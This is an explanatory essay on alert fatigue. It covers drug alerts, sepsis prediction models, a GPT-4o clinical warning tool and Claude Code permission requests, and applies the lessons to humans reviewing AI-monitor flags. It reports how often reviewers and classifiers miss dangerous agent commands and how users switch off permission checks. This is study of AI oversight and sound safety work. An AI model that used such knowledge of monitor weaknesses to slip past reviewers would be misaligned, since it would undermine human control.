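CAD marks appear on images a radiologist is already examining, but most hospital warnings interrupt someone doing something else. When a doctor orders a drug, for example, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another prescription. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Doctors override most of these warnings, and researchers usually blame alert fatigue, the decline in attention among people who receive many warnings.

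### Override rates and error rates

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies from before and after the 2006 review.

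Overriding a warning is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) checked 382 drug alerts against patients' records and found only 28 (7%) clinically relevant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 93% of them. The researchers chose these drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher among drug alerts in general.

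Two kinds of alert can have the same override rate but very different error rates. The table uses figures from a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, as reported by Poly and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Alert about | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
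|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they made about eleven times as many inappropriate overrides of the kidney alerts.

For drug-interaction alerts, the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts and the reviewers' criteria. Still, all five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

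If a company's reviewers dismiss 95% of a probe's flags, the company can't tell from that figure whether the reviewers are careless or the probe is inaccurate. To find out, it would need someone else to recheck a sample of the dismissed flags.

### Workload and repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a warning as they get used to it.

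One study used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The clinics' software issued about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, but each additional reminder per visit lowered the acceptance rate by 30% (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). For example, a rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The acceptance rate also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

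These results come from comparing clinicians with one another, so they don't prove that repetition causes people to ignore reminders. A clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder may get it again at the patient's next visit, so low acceptance could also cause repetition.

The evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no steady decline in acceptance of six new reminders after their launch. But they also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

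### Responding as often as the alarm is right

In laboratory experiments, James Bliss and co-workers found that most people match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they respond to about 30% of alarms if about 30% have been correct.

Matching is a poor strategy when the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of hazards and a share *p* of its alarms are correct. Someone who responds to a share *p* of the alarms at random will act on only

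*s* × *p*

of the hazards. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 agent tasks are harmful. With a low threshold, a probe flags 9 of them along with 81 harmless tasks, so 10% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who matches that rate acts on 0.9 harmful tasks on average. With a higher threshold, the probe flags 6 harmful tasks and 6 harmless ones. Half of the flags are then correct, and the reviewer acts on 3 harmful tasks.

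In the earlier formula for the gain from flagging, *r*, the chance that a reviewer acts properly on a correct flag, was fixed. If reviewers instead match their response rate to the share of flags that are correct, *r* falls as false alarms increase, and a more sensitive probe can lead to fewer corrections. Reviewers who examine each case should do better, because they can recognise some of the false alarms, but they may stop examining cases when most flags turn out to be wrong.

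Joachim Meyer distinguishes between compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when no warning sounds. In experiments by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and co-workers, missed hazards mainly reduced reliance, as might be expected, but false alarms tended to reduce reliance as well, not just compliance. It could be useful for reviewers to rely on a detector somewhat less, since too much reliance leads to the automation bias seen with CAD, but they would then have to check more cases themselves.

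### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. One of the most common systems comes from Epic, a supplier of software for electronic patient records.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

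The model added even less to what clinicians already knew. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays flagged. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) explains that the model had partly learned to detect clinicians' suspicions. A headline figure of 87% for identifying high-risk patients fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A detector that depends on the reviewer's own actions can appear accurate but provide little new information.

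According to the same commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. That is close to the 12% of alerts that were correct in the 2021 study, as matching would predict, but the figures come from separate studies and their similarity may be a coincidence.

Epic has since released a better model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits. The table shows its results with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

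| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Even with the improved model, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and when Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold separately, only 2% to 4% came in the four hours before sepsis began.

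TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins, seems to have had better results. Adams and co-workers published a prospective study in 2022 of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

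The study compared prompt responses with slow ones but did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded, which left the comparison open to confounding. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives an example. Patients whose alerts went unanswered for more than three hours may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams, which could have raised their risk of death with or without an alert. Patients with unusual symptoms might also get a slower response and be harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for many such factors but could not rule them all out.

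This comparison also did not include patients treated without TREWS, so it does not measure how many lives the alerts saved. It suggests that an alert's value depends on a prompt response. The contrast with Epic is hard to interpret because the two systems differed in their training data, what they predicted and how much support hospitals gave them. Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design TREWS from the start, which may have made its alerts easier to act on.

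### A language model that warns clinicians

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested warnings from a language model. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks it in the background and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

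*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 officers who had this tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

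At first, officers often ignored the red warnings. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, including visits by officers without the tool, for whom the software ran silently. The share began at 35% to 40% in both groups. After Penda improved the software and began coaching the officers, it fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards.

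The physicians rated written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. They also agreed only moderately on which visits contained errors. Staff at Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

A later trial measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The records showed better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients.

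The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. Some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool, which would make its effect look smaller.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified. False alarms therefore can't be the only reason people fail to act on warnings. Even if every outright refusal was unjustified, more than two thirds of the unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed at least some of the advice.

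### Approving a coding agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

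An approval rate, like an override rate, does not measure how often users make mistakes, because most commands are safe to approve. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure is hard to compare with the approval rate for commands.

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

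People and the classifier missed the same commands more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, when independent errors would have led them to catch about 16. The error correlation, φ, is only about 0.09, but adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the classifier the default. Even so, the difference between 14% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

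Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

None of these studies tested people reviewing flags from an activation probe. Claude Code uses a probe to look for hostile instructions in web pages and files, but its warnings go to Claude and not to a person. How reviewers would respond to a probe's flags has to be inferred from studies of other kinds of warning.

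### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to issue fewer warnings. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital stopped irrelevant alerts. They suggest removing repeats, which made up about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings that a typical clinician received. Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing a patient's sepsis alerts after each one, but they only simulated this and did not test it with staff.

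Poly and colleagues propose starting with alerts whose overrides are nearly always appropriate, such as those for allergies. The drawback is that doctors in Nanji's study accepted 23% of the allergy alerts, and some of those may have prevented serious harm.

A second automatic check can also reduce the number of warnings. Claude Code's classifier has a fast first stage that wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions. A slower second stage rechecks flagged actions, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. But in a test with only 52 dangerous actions, it also raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer one. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

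Penda's software sorts warnings into tiers and interrupts only for severe cases. Penda's staff had to adjust the thresholds repeatedly. Early versions showed too many red warnings about missing details in patients' histories, and in one version acknowledging a warning could trigger another. The first design also had no green tick, so officers waited to see whether a warning was coming. Neither Penda study compared this design with one without tiers, so the effect of the tiers alone is unknown. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) concludes that tiers, compulsory explanations for overriding severe alerts, and software that learns which alerts to suppress have each proved feasible in single-site studies.

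The timing of a warning also affects how people respond to it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. Penda first tried checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, officers had often explained the treatment to the patient and were reluctant to change it, so Penda instead ran the check each time an officer finished a part of the record.

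Some of the most encouraging evidence is for giving reviewers feedback. Penda told each officer how often their visits ended with an unresolved red warning and how they ranked among their colleagues, and experienced colleagues offered coaching. Unresolved warnings fell by about half, but Penda had also made the software faster during the first month, so the feedback may explain only part of the drop. The officers who ignored the most warnings were getting worse by the end of the study.

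This kind of feedback rewards agreement with the software. That is reasonable if nearly all the warnings are correct, as the expert panel found at Penda. If most of a probe's flags are false, the company using it would need to score its reviewers on cases where the company already knows the right answer, including false flags they should dismiss.
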